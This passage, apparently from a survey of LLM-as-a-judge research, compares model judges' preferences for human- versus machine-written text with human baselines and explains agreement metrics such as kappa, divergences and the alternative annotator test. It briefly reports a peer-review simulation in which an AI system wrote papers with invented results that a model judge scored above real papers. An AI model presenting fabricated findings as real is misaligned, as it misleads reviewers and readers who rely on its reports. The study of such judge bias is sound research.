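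Suppose a judge chose the AI excerpt for quality 45% of the time. It would lean toward machine-written text by 18 points compared with the MFA readers (27%), but toward human-written text by 12 points compared with the general readers (57%). The direction of the lean would depend on the comparison group in this way for any judge between 27% and 57%. Pooling the votes doesn't help much. General readers cast 19 of every 22 votes in this round, so the pooled share is about 53%, close to their own figure and far from the experts'.

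The right baseline depends on whose choices the judge is supposed to replace or predict. A publisher using a model to screen manuscripts in place of its editors would want the expert baseline. A bookseller trying to predict what customers will enjoy would want the general-reader baseline, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their general readers are closer to the book-buying public.

Fine-tuning moved both MFA readers and general readers toward the AI text, and the gap between the two groups on quality shrank from about 31 points to 12. The researchers link the MFA readers' shift to the loss of recognisable machine style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, MFA readers were less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram rated as more machine-like, while general readers' choices were much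 less closely related to the ratings. The MFA readers may have disliked the clichés themselves, or they may have recognised the text as AI-written and marked it down for that reason. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and the second would mean that the expert baseline was not entirely blind.

Another reason for caution is that the MFA readers were judging their peers' work and may share tastes they learned in the same programmes. The second round also used only 30 AI excerpts, each paired with three human ones, so many of its 4,320 judgements were of the same texts.

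*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports results for the same excerpts by majority vote among the three experts who judged each pair. Under in-context prompting, the majority preferred the AI excerpt on quality in 17.3% of pairs, while about 27% of individual votes favored it. Using the majority figure as the human baseline would add about 10 points to the measured gap between a model judge and the experts.

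The readers' explanations suggest why general readers and experts differed. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and what a scene revealed about a character. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences.

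### Other texts and other experts

Earlier studies also found that experts preferred human writing and lay readers often did not, but those studies used different texts. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They converted each reader's scores into preferences between pairs of texts. Business students preferred the AI text 57.59% of the time, creative-writing students 22.95%, and two panels of literary experts 13.12% and 2.16%.

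It is unclear from these figures how much of the drop is due to the readers, because the texts they compared also differed. The business students compared short film synopses by a small language model with synopses from public film databases, while the panel at 2.16% compared stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from *The New Yorker*. The creative-writing students' low figure combines results for 12 models of very different quality, and GPT-4 on its own scored higher than the human writers on most criteria.

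The rest of the analysis gives better evidence about readers. Marco and colleagues trained a separate program for each reader to predict their preferences from 17 text features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in sentiment. They grouped readers by the features that best predicted their choices, without using information about expertise. The choices of one group, mostly lay readers, depended more on sentence complexity and readability, while those of the other, mostly experts, depended more on themes, rhythm and emotional tone. Both groups included creative-writing students.

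Experts in other fields do not necessarily favour human text. In Miletić and Falk's study, 20 researchers compared passages from papers in their own field with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. On average, they found the polished versions clearer and more exciting. They were far more divided on authenticity and trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the originals and others strongly favouring the polished versions. A human baseline for judgments of clarity would therefore not be suitable for judgments of trustworthiness, even with the same readers.

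In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists in language technology which texts they preferred in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. Each choice included one human text, two machine texts and a "none of the above" option. The specialists chose the human text in about half of cases, which suggests a lean toward human writing, since picking at random among the three texts would select it a third of the time. They tended to prefer the human text when they could tell which one it was. On the texts where they found this harder, they chose machine text at least two-thirds of the time. Random picking would also select machine text two-thirds of the time, so this is weak evidence that people prefer machine writing when they don't recognise it.

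### When the baseline changes item by item

A human baseline can look stable overall and still differ on individual pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied this in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had rated each comparison. Because all the answers were machine-written, the results concern agreement about quality, not a preference for human or machine text.

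The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, so those items had no expert majority. Experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the rule for breaking such ties. Jha avoided this problem by using the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% where they chose opposite winners. Some of this disagreement would also occur between two pairs of crowd workers, since two votes are a small sample.

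Most of these differences cancelled out in the totals. Replacing experts with crowd workers changed each model's overall win rate by less than 3 points and left the ranking of the six models the same. The effect in the literary study was 31 points, so the choice of readers may matter less for everyday chatbot answers than for fiction. It still matters for checking a judge's verdicts one at a time.

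Jha compared three open models with crowd workers and experts. On items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agreed with the crowd 53.8% of the time and with the experts 46.9%. The other two judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4, also agreed more with the crowd, by 5.2 and 3.7 points. With all items included, the differences for the three judges fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were no longer clearly different from zero. All three judges agreed more with the crowd, but the differences are small, and three models are too few to show that this holds for judges in general.

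Jha doesn't know the cause. One untested possibility is that developers trained these models on preferences from paid crowd workers. If so, a crowd baseline would overstate how closely the judges match people in general, because similar workers had already shaped the judges' preferences.

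## Scoring agreement between a judge and people

Jha used percent agreement, the share of pairs on which two verdicts match, to compare judges with experts and crowd workers. Researchers also use several other measures, and a judge can score well on one and poorly on another.

In the formulas below, h is the share of people who choose the machine-written text in a given pair, and j is the judge's share.

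### Overall shares

In this notation, the judge–human gap is

gap = average of (j − h) over all pairs

The gap between how often a judge and people choose the human-written text can be zero even when their choices differ, because positive and negative differences cancel out. Suppose people choose the human-written description for hotels 1 to 50 and the machine-written one for hotels 51 to 100, while the judge does the opposite. Both choose the human-written text in 50 of 100 pairs, so the gap is zero, but they disagree about every hotel.

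In the original hotel example, people chose the machine's description for 60 hotels and the judge for 70. They could therefore disagree about anywhere from 10 to 70 hotels. The gap between the two totals is a good measure of whether a judge favours one kind of text overall, but it gives little information about individual pairs.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, found a similar problem with ratings. They adjusted a model's coherence scores using the overall distribution of people's scores. If the model had only been too generous or too strict, this should have brought its scores close to people's. The average error fell from 1.62 points to 1.16 on HANNA, a collection of short stories, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated from 1 to 5. They concluded that the model and people judged coherence by different standards.

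### Percent agreement

For a single pair, the probability that the judge agrees with a randomly chosen person is

agreement = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)

When more than half of people prefer one text, a judge gets the highest percent agreement by always choosing that text, so a judge that reproduces the human split scores lower. Suppose 70% of people prefer a machine-written description of a hotel to a human-written one. A judge that always chooses the machine's description agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while a judge that chooses it 70% of the time, as people do, agrees only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

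Two randomly chosen people also agree 58% of the time on this pair. The judge that always picks the more popular text agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, but its choice does not show that 30% of them prefer the other text.

Comparing the judge with the majority makes this difference larger. The judge that always chooses the machine's text scores 100%, while the one that reproduces the split scores 70%, as would a randomly chosen person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that people in general also disagree with majority labels, so even a human annotator would not get a perfect score. A judge's agreement with the majority is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for people.

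Percent agreement can also fail to show a judge's bias toward machine-written text. When people are evenly split on a pair, the formula gives 50% whichever text the judge chooses, so a judge could choose the machine's text on every such pair without lowering its agreement. If people were evenly split on 40 of the 100 hotels, those choices would add 20 points to the judge–human gap.

### Cohen's kappa

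If people choose the machine's description for 90 of 100 hotels, a judge that always chooses it without reading anything will match them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of choices would match if they kept their overall shares but were unrelated. For the judge that always chooses the machine's text, chance agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is zero. With shares of 60% and 70%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. If the judge and people agreed on 75 of the 100 hotels, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.46.

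The same percent agreement can give very different kappas, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often the judge and people each choose the machine's text. If they agree on 90% of pairs, kappa is 0.80 when both choose the machine's text half the time and 0.44 when both choose it 90% of the time. Kappas from sets with different proportions of machine wins are therefore hard to compare.

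A judge that reproduces the split in human preferences still gets a lower kappa than one that always picks the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer the machine's text for half the hotels and 70% prefer the owner's text for the other half. Measured against random individuals, the judge that picks the majority's choice has a kappa of 0.40. The judge that reproduces the split has a kappa of 0.16, the same as the kappa between two random individuals.

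Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. It can be used with groups of raters, even when each person judges only some of the pairs. Neither measure takes the direction of disagreements into account, so they cannot show whether a judge leans toward human-written or machine-written text.

### Correlation of shares

With several people per pair, researchers can check whether the judge's share rises and falls with the people's share. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation:

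r = covariance of j and h / (standard deviation of j × standard deviation of h)

It runs from −1 to 1. The judge that disagreed about every hotel would have a correlation of −1 despite its gap of zero.

Unlike the gap, correlation does not detect a judge's overall lean toward or against the machine's text. If the judge's share is 20 points above the people's share on every pair, the correlation is still 1, because adding a constant does not change it. Stretching the shares does not change it either, so the correlation could also be 1 when people's shares run from 45% to 55% and the judge's run from 10% to 90%. A high correlation shows only that the judge and people find the machine's text relatively better on the same pairs.

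Correlation tends to be higher when some pairs are very one-sided and others are close, and it is undefined if either share is the same on every pair. With few readers per pair, random variation in h pulls the correlation toward zero.

### Distances between distributions

A distance measures how far the judge's split on a pair is from the human split. Let P be the people's shares for the possible answers and Q the judge's. Three common distances are

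total variation = ½ Σ |P − Q|

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler and JS for Jensen–Shannon. Each sum covers all possible answers, and M is the average of P and Q. All three distances are zero when the judge reproduces the human split exactly. With two possible answers, total variation is the absolute difference between j and h.

The table applies these formulas to a pair on which 70% of people choose the machine's text.

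| Judge's share | Agreement with a random person | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 58% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 69.6% | 0.29 | 0.098 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.117 | infinite |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret, since 0.20 means the judge would have to change 20% of its verdicts to match people. Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises overconfidence much more heavily and becomes infinite if the judge gives no probability to an answer that some people chose, so a few overconfident verdicts can dominate an average. It also changes if P and Q are swapped. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, but its values have no simple meaning.

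These distances don't show which way a judge differs from people. They also can't be negative, so random variation in people's votes tends to inflate them. Suppose people in general and a judge are both evenly split on each pair. With three readers per pair, the votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the average total variation is 0.25 even though the judge matches people in general exactly.

Researchers also need to compute the distance on each pair before averaging. For the judge that disagreed about every hotel, both overall distributions are 50–50, so the distance between them would be zero, just like the gap.

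### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures comes with a natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. They ask whether the judge represents the rest of a group at least as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

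1. Leave out one person. On each item, score the judge by the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer, and score the person left out in the same way.
2. Count how often the judge's score is at least as high as that person's. This share is the judge's advantage probability. Calculate the person's advantage probability over the judge in the same way, so that ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's advantage probability is significantly higher than the person's minus a cost margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper and faster.
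4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several related tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose two readers choose the machine's description of a hotel, one reader chooses the owner's, and the judge chooses the machine's. If either reader who chose the machine's is left out, the judge ties with that reader, because they gave the same answer. If the reader who chose the owner's is left out, the judge wins, because both remaining readers agree with it. The judge therefore does at least as well as each reader on this item.

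The cost margin strongly affects the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2, a judge with an advantage probability of 0.75 can pass against a person with 0.85. When they varied the margin, almost every judge passed on almost every dataset at margins above 0.3, and almost every judge failed at margins below 0.05. A judge that passes is good enough given its lower cost, but it may still be worse than a person.

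None of the six models tested, including GPT-4o, passed on 120 comparisons of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, even with a margin of 0.2. GPT-4o did best, matching the majority 68% of the time with an average advantage probability of 0.77, but it didn't win against any of the three experts. Each comparison had about two expert verdicts on average, so leaving out one expert usually left only one other to compare with.

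A newer model passed on a different pairwise task. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash and three graduate students made 50 blind comparisons between descriptions. The model's advantage probability averaged 0.897 and the students' averaged 0.885. With a margin of 0.15, the model beat all three students. Its lead of 0.012 on 50 items is far too small to be significant, so its wins depended on the margin.

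The test can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. When people rated the consistency of news summaries, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and had an advantage probability of 0.87, while the other models were around 0.45. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer answers. They also warn that researchers could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak annotators, and recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree with one another.

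Another practical limit is that several people have to label the same items. For data without shared annotators, *AltRA-Test* instead tests whether the judge agrees with the human labels statistically no worse than people agree with each other.

### Which judge is best

Calderon and colleagues prove that the way the test scores answers determines which judge has a perfect advantage probability. If the score is accuracy, meaning the share of people who gave the same answer after one person is left out, the best judge always predicts the majority answer. A left-out person who chose the majority answer ties with this judge. Someone who chose a different answer loses, because leaving them out removes a vote for their own answer and none for the judge's.

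If the answers are numbers and the score is based on squared error, the best judge predicts the mean of everyone's answers. This overall mean lies between the left-out person's answer and the mean of the others' answers, so it is at least as close to the others' mean as the left-out person's answer is.

A judge can lower its squared error by reporting the proportion of people who prefer each text. If a vote for the machine's text counts as 1 and a vote for the owner's as 0, the mean on the 70–30 pair is 0.7. A judge that reports 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 against a random person's vote, while one that reports 1 has an expected error of 0.30. A judge that instead gives a single verdict, choosing the machine's text 70% of the time, has an expected error of 0.42. The squared error is then 1 when the judge and the person disagree and 0 when they agree, and they disagree 42% of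 the time.

The way of using a model that gives the highest accuracy may not give the lowest mean squared error. In Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o on MT-Bench, accuracy was highest, at 87.3%, when the model reasoned before choosing between two options, and the mean squared error was 0.136. When the model used a five-point preference scale without reasoning, accuracy fell to 85.8%, but the error also fell, to 0.087.

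### An example with persuasive arguments

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to one set of votes in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. They asked 288 people from Prolific which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Each person judged 10 of 50 pairs, so each pair got about 58 votes, and ties were not allowed. GPT-5-mini judged the same 50 pairs. A language model had written all the arguments, so the results show agreement about persuasiveness but not whether people or the judge prefer human or machine text.

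| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 56.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha between people | 0.118 |
| Average share of people in the majority | 65.2% |
| Judge's agreement with the majority | 72.0% |
| Correlation between the judge's choices and people's shares | 0.493 |
| Judge's average advantage probability | 0.841 |

The judge matched the majority of 58 people on 36 of 50 pairs (72.0%), while a typical participant was in the majority 65.2% of the time. The judge's figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unclear whether it did better than a typical participant. Bamberger and colleagues point out that 72.0% is well above the 56.0% agreement between two people, but that comparison is less fair because a majority of 58 people is much easier to predict than one person's choice.

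If the judge was equally likely to match large and small majorities, the other figures imply that it agreed with a random person 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 = 57% of the time. It matched large majorities somewhat more often than small ones, which raises the estimate to about 59%. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, or slightly more.

The correlation of 0.493 looks low partly because the judge gave one choice for each pair, while the share of people choosing each side varied. The average majority was 15.2 points from an even split, and the agreement figures imply that people's shares had a standard deviation of about 18.4 points. If the majorities favoured each side about equally, a judge that matched every majority would have the highest possible correlation, roughly 15.2/18.4, or 0.83.

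The advantage probability looks high partly because ties count in the judge's favour. A judge that tossed a coin would match the majority half the time. The other half, it would pick the less popular argument and tie with the 34.8% of people who also chose it. Its advantage probability would therefore be about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.348 = 0.67. The actual figure of 0.841 is about halfway between this and 1, the score of a judge that always matches the majority.

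Bamberger and colleagues did not use the test's pass mark, because ten pairs per person were too few to test whether the judge, GPT-5-mini, beat each participant. Their evidence supports the claim that the judge was about as representative as a typical participant, on a question where people agreed only slightly more often than chance. This is narrower than their own conclusion that the judge is well aligned with human judgement on this topic.

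### Training judges on the full vote

Training a judge only on majority verdicts doesn't teach it how divided people are. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained two small open models on the share of people who chose each answer. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities. A smaller term in the training objective rewards the model for predicting the most common answer, which makes training more stable.

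On the MT-Bench comparisons, where people could choose either answer or a tie, the divergence for Qwen2.5-7B was 3.36 before training. Training on majority labels reduced it to 0.83, and training on full vote shares reduced it to 0.68. Accuracy in predicting the most common answer rose only slightly, from 62.0% to 63.0% with majority labels and 63.6% with vote shares. GPT-4o without extra training was more accurate, at 68.5%, but it predicted the split of votes less well than either trained version of Qwen, with a divergence of 2.48.

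Most of the improvement in Qwen's divergence came from training on human labels, even when they gave only the majority choice. The rest depended on also training the model on slightly altered vote shares, chosen to make its error as large as possible. Chen and colleagues added this step because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the true shares. Without it, the divergence on MT-Bench was 0.831, almost the same as with majority labels (0.833).

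The small number of votes makes this less surprising. Wang and colleagues count 3,355 human judgements for 1,814 comparisons in the MT-Bench data, and only 961 comparisons have more than one. The benefit was larger on two datasets in which five people judged the logical relationship between sentences. Using full vote shares reduced Qwen's divergence from 0.72 to 0.31 on one and from 0.74 to 0.23 on the other, again with almost no change in accuracy. The tasks also differ, so the number of votes may not be the only reason.

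### Does a judge's uncertainty match human disagreement?

A judge without this training could still help predict disagreement if it were less certain about the pairs that divide people. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human judgements. They ranked the comparisons by the standard deviation of people's answers and by that of the judge's probabilities, then correlated the two rankings. For GPT-4o, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the model scored the answers, and close to zero when the model chose between them directly.

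These correlations are weak, although the small number of votes probably lowers them. If two people happen to agree, their votes have a standard deviation of zero, even if the wider population is evenly split. On HelpSteer2, another dataset with several human ratings per answer, GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated at 0.36 with human disagreement about correctness, but at about zero with disagreement about complexity and verbosity.

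Using the judge's full probabilities also helped little in predicting how people split on pairs. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to match people's judgements. Mistaking a win for a tie therefore counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a loss. When GPT-4o chose between two answers without reasoning first, its average distance from people's judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.203 with the full probabilities and 0.226 with only its most likely answer. A single average verdict did better than the full probabilities in a version of the measure that penalises large errors more.

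The persuasion data shows a similar result, with many more votes per pair. Bamberger and colleagues grouped the 50 pairs by how far apart GPT-5-mini had ranked the two arguments in earlier comparisons. Two people agreed 58.4% of the time on the pairs ranked close together, 51.5% on the middle group and 58.3% on those ranked far apart. People showed no clear tendency to agree more on pairs the model had ranked further apart, though each group had only 16 or 17 pairs.

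## Human-written against machine-written text with authorship hidden

In July 2025, Laurito and colleagues published the founding experiments on blind choices between human-written and machine-written text, using models from 2023 and 2024. Haverals and Martin also included an unlabelled condition, mainly as a baseline for measuring the effect of labels. Later studies cover text by newer models and longer documents, but most do not report how often humans chose each text in the same pairs.

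### Products, paper abstracts and films

Laurito and colleagues collected descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote competing texts. The same five models then chose between the human and machine texts, including their own, and saw each pair in both orders.

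The prompts asked the model to recommend a product, pick one paper for a literature review, or recommend a film to buy, not to judge which text was better written. Both texts in a pair described the same item, so Laurito and colleagues presumed that an assistant had no good reason to favour the item with the machine-written description.

The writing models received different material for each kind of item. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, leaving out the colourful language, and the writing model worked from the title and that list. For abstracts, the model received the paper with its abstract removed. It was also given a word limit, because its abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year, so any plot details had to come from its training data.

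For the human baseline, the team recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, six for each kind of item. The machine-written texts they judged came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Laurito and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Item | Writer | People | Models | Judge–human gap |
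|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 points |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 points |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

The gap is positive in five of the six rows. For products, people clearly preferred the human-written descriptions, while models chose GPT-4's almost nine times out of ten. For abstracts and film summaries, by contrast, people and models both leaned toward GPT-4's text, the models more strongly.

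The bias b from the earlier formula accounts for how evenly matched the texts are. If people choose on quality alone, b is about 2.7 for GPT-4's product descriptions, 1.6 for GPT-3.5's, 0.8 and 0.4 for the two sets of abstracts, 0.5 for GPT-4's film summaries and zero for GPT-3.5's. The six rows stay in the same order, and the values for products are still well above the rest.

Models also responded more than people did when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the writer. The share of choices that went to the machine-written text rose by 23 points among models and 7 among people for products, 18 and 12 for abstracts, and 14 and 1 for films. GPT-4's texts may have been better in ways that the six human readers missed, or closer to a style that models prefer.

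The two texts in a pair did not always carry the same information. A model that summarised a film from memory could describe different parts of the plot, and a chooser might reasonably prefer the film that sounded more interesting. The list of product features may have left out details that buyers want, which could help explain why people preferred the human descriptions but would make the models' opposite preference harder to defend.

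Sales talk explains little of the preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. In an earlier preprint from 2024, which covered products and abstracts and used a partly different set of eight choosing models, Laurito and colleagues compared their usual prompt with one that did not ask for a description attractive to buyers. Without that request, the average share of choices going to GPT-3.5's descriptions fell from about 67% to 61%, but the share for GPT-4's stayed at 83%.

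Qwen1.5-4B, the smallest of those models, picked the machine's text between 50% and 56% of the time, regardless of item or writer. It may have been unbiased, or it may have been unable to tell the texts apart with only 4 billion parameters. Position bias can also pull larger models' rates toward 50%. In the published experiments, GPT-4 chose the first summary 73% of the time when comparing its own film summaries with human ones, so the models' 70% rate of choosing machine text for films may understate their preference.

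The models may also have been reacting against something in the human texts. Laurito and colleagues point out that human writing carries signs of the writer's race, class, gender or nationality, and that models may penalise some of these signs. Machine prose mostly lacks such signs. Their data can't show whether the models preferred machine style itself or disliked signs of particular groups.

### What happens to "no preference"

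The preprint reports how often people said they had no preference. The last two columns below show the share choosing the machine's text, with and without those answers in the total.

| Item and writer | Machine's text | Human's text | No preference | Share of all answers | Share of actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 94 | 185 | 42 | 29% | 34% |
| Products, GPT-4 | 59 | 138 | 17 | 28% | 30% |
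| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 114 | 100 | 35 | 46% | 53% |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 167 | 88 | 24 | 60% | 65% |

Laurito and colleagues calculated the share for people from all answers, but excluded invalid answers when calculating the share for models. This difference in denominators always lowers the human figure and widens the gap.

Counting only actual choices changes which text people seem to prefer for GPT-3.5's abstracts. The machine's abstract won 114 of all 249 answers (46%) but 114 of the 214 choices (53%). The eight choosers in the preprint picked GPT-3.5's abstract 58% of the time on average, so the gap between them and people shrinks from 12 points to about 5. People's share has a standard error of at least 3.4 points, and more if each reader had a consistent taste, so the true gap could be zero. The gap falls from 13 points to 8 for GPT-4's abstracts, and only from 55 to 53 for GPT-4's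 products.

The published version probably also includes "no preference" answers in the total. Its 29% for GPT-3.5's product descriptions matches the preprint's share of all answers, whereas leaving out "no preference" would have given 34%. The other published shares for products and abstracts don't match the preprint's counts under either method, so the votes must have changed. If 14% of the published answers about GPT-3.5's abstracts were "no preference", as in the preprint, leaving them out would raise people's share from 49% to 57% and cut the gap from 11 points to 3.

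In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues called the result for abstracts inconclusive, because models might write better abstracts than scientists do. They added that an abstract is a sample of the paper's prose, so a reader can fairly judge the paper by it. A product's description is much weaker evidence about the product. The evidence for bias in these experiments therefore comes mainly from the products, where the gap is far too large to be explained by how ties were treated.

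### Expert readers and research papers

A small group of research assistants is a weak baseline for scientific writing. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. They compared anonymous drafts of literature reviews written by people and by AI systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They answered five questions about the drafts, including which one they would rather have as a starting point for research. On that question, machine drafts beat human drafts in 208 of 904 matches (23%), excluding ties and matches in which both drafts were judged bad.

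Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the matches in their collection to Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025. They report its choices as Elo ratings, not win rates. In the ratings based on the experts' choices, the human drafts ranked first among ten sources, 220 points ahead of GPT-5.2. In those based on Qwen's choices, GPT-5.2 ranked first and the human drafts ranked eighth, 2,180 points behind it.

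On the usual Elo scale, the experts' ratings imply that GPT-5.2 would beat a human draft about 22% of the time, while Qwen's ratings imply that it would almost always win. The second figure is extrapolated from a statistical model that Zhao and colleagues fitted to matches between all ten sources, rather than measured directly. Still, the human drafts' fall from first place in the experts' ranking to eighth in Qwen's is a strong sign that Qwen favoured them far less than the experts did.

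Two of the experts agreed on the more useful draft 86% of the time, so their choices were not random. Qwen agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen on 75% of matches, which suggests that the two models shared some preferences that the experts did not.

Some of the difference may come from the instructions. Zhao and colleagues gave the experts a guide with examples and warned them against overvaluing fluent prose, long lists of citations or generic suggestions for future work. Qwen got a minimal prompt that forced it to choose. A fairer test would give the experts and Qwen the same guide. Like the MFA readers of literary excerpts, the experts may also have recognised machine drafts and marked them down for that reason.

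*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) simulated peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It paired each of 100 human papers, on ten topics, with a paper that an AI system wrote from the human paper's keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played the reviewers, the authors replying to them and the area chair, and scored every paper. The AI's paper got the higher score in 66% of pairs, the human's in 26%, and 8% were ties. With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, 78% of the AI's papers and 49% of the human ones would have been accepted.

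This preference is odd because the AI system did not run its experiments. To save time, Li and colleagues had it predict the results and write them up as findings. The judge therefore rated papers with invented results above papers with real ones, although it had no direct way to detect that the results were invented.

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest differences in the judge's scores, which averaged 6.5 for the AI's papers and 5.68 for the human ones. People chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI's paper 33.3%, which seems to be the reverse of the judge's preference. The judge must have preferred the AI's paper in close to 100% of these pairs, so the 66% is the wrong figure to compare with people's choices.

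Choosing the pairs this way also exaggerates disagreement. Any judge's scores contain some chance error, and the largest differences tend to occur where that error favoured the AI's paper. People might have agreed with the judge more often on a random sample. The percentages fit 17 votes against 10, with 3 for neither, and a 17–10 split could easily come from readers with no overall preference. The check shows that people did not share the judge's strong preference on those pairs, but it does not give a good estimate of the gap over all 100.

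In a more closely controlled test, Li and colleagues had a model reword the human papers paragraph by paragraph. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. This 0.25-point gain is almost as large as the 0.28-point gap between the AI's papers and the lower-scoring human ones in the main comparison. The content was meant to stay the same, so the judge was responding to the wording. But rewording can also make a paper clearer, so some of the gain may have been deserved.

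### Short stories scored one at a time

For fiction, the result depends a lot on how it is measured. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and 20 stories by each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models were given different prompts from the same forum, so the human and machine stories can't be paired by prompt.

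115 people rated the stories blind on eleven qualities, from 1 to 5, and each story got about two ratings. Their ratings of human and machine stories did not differ significantly on nine qualities. They rated the machine stories higher on the other two, authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration (3.54 against 3.17). The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven. It gave every machine story 5 out of 5 on six qualities, including originality and creativity.

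These significance tests make the contrast look larger than it is. For overall creativity, people rated the machine stories 0.11 points above the human ones, and the judge rated them 0.10 points above. Only the judge's difference is significant, because its scores varied much less than people's. Averaged over all eleven qualities, the machine stories' lead was about 0.14 points with people and 0.40 with the judge. This difference is real and in the expected direction, but smaller than eleven significant results against two would suggest.

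Many of the judge's scores were also at the top of the scale, which could hide a stronger preference. Suppose that every human story that scored below 5 for creativity got a 4. About 10% of all the human stories would then lose to a machine story and the rest would tie, so a randomly chosen machine story would have a preference proportion of 55% with ties split evenly. These scores don't show whether the judge would choose evenly between tied stories or pick the machine's every time, but a direct comparison of the stories would.

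Translation is another problem for the human baseline. Of the 115 people, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, while each machine had translated its own. Anyone who read in Italian was therefore comparing only machine-written wording, even when a person had invented the story. If many people read in Italian, their nearly equal ratings reflect plot more than prose style, and they are a poor baseline for a judge that may have been reacting to style.

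Tutone and colleagues used one open model as their judge and could not test whether newer commercial models behave the same way. The models that wrote the text in their study are about a year newer than the judge. In Zhao and colleagues' work, the writer, GPT-5.2, is also newer than the judge, Qwen3-235B. Both studies are therefore better evidence of how older models judge recent prose than of how the strongest current models would.

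### Strong preferences without a human baseline

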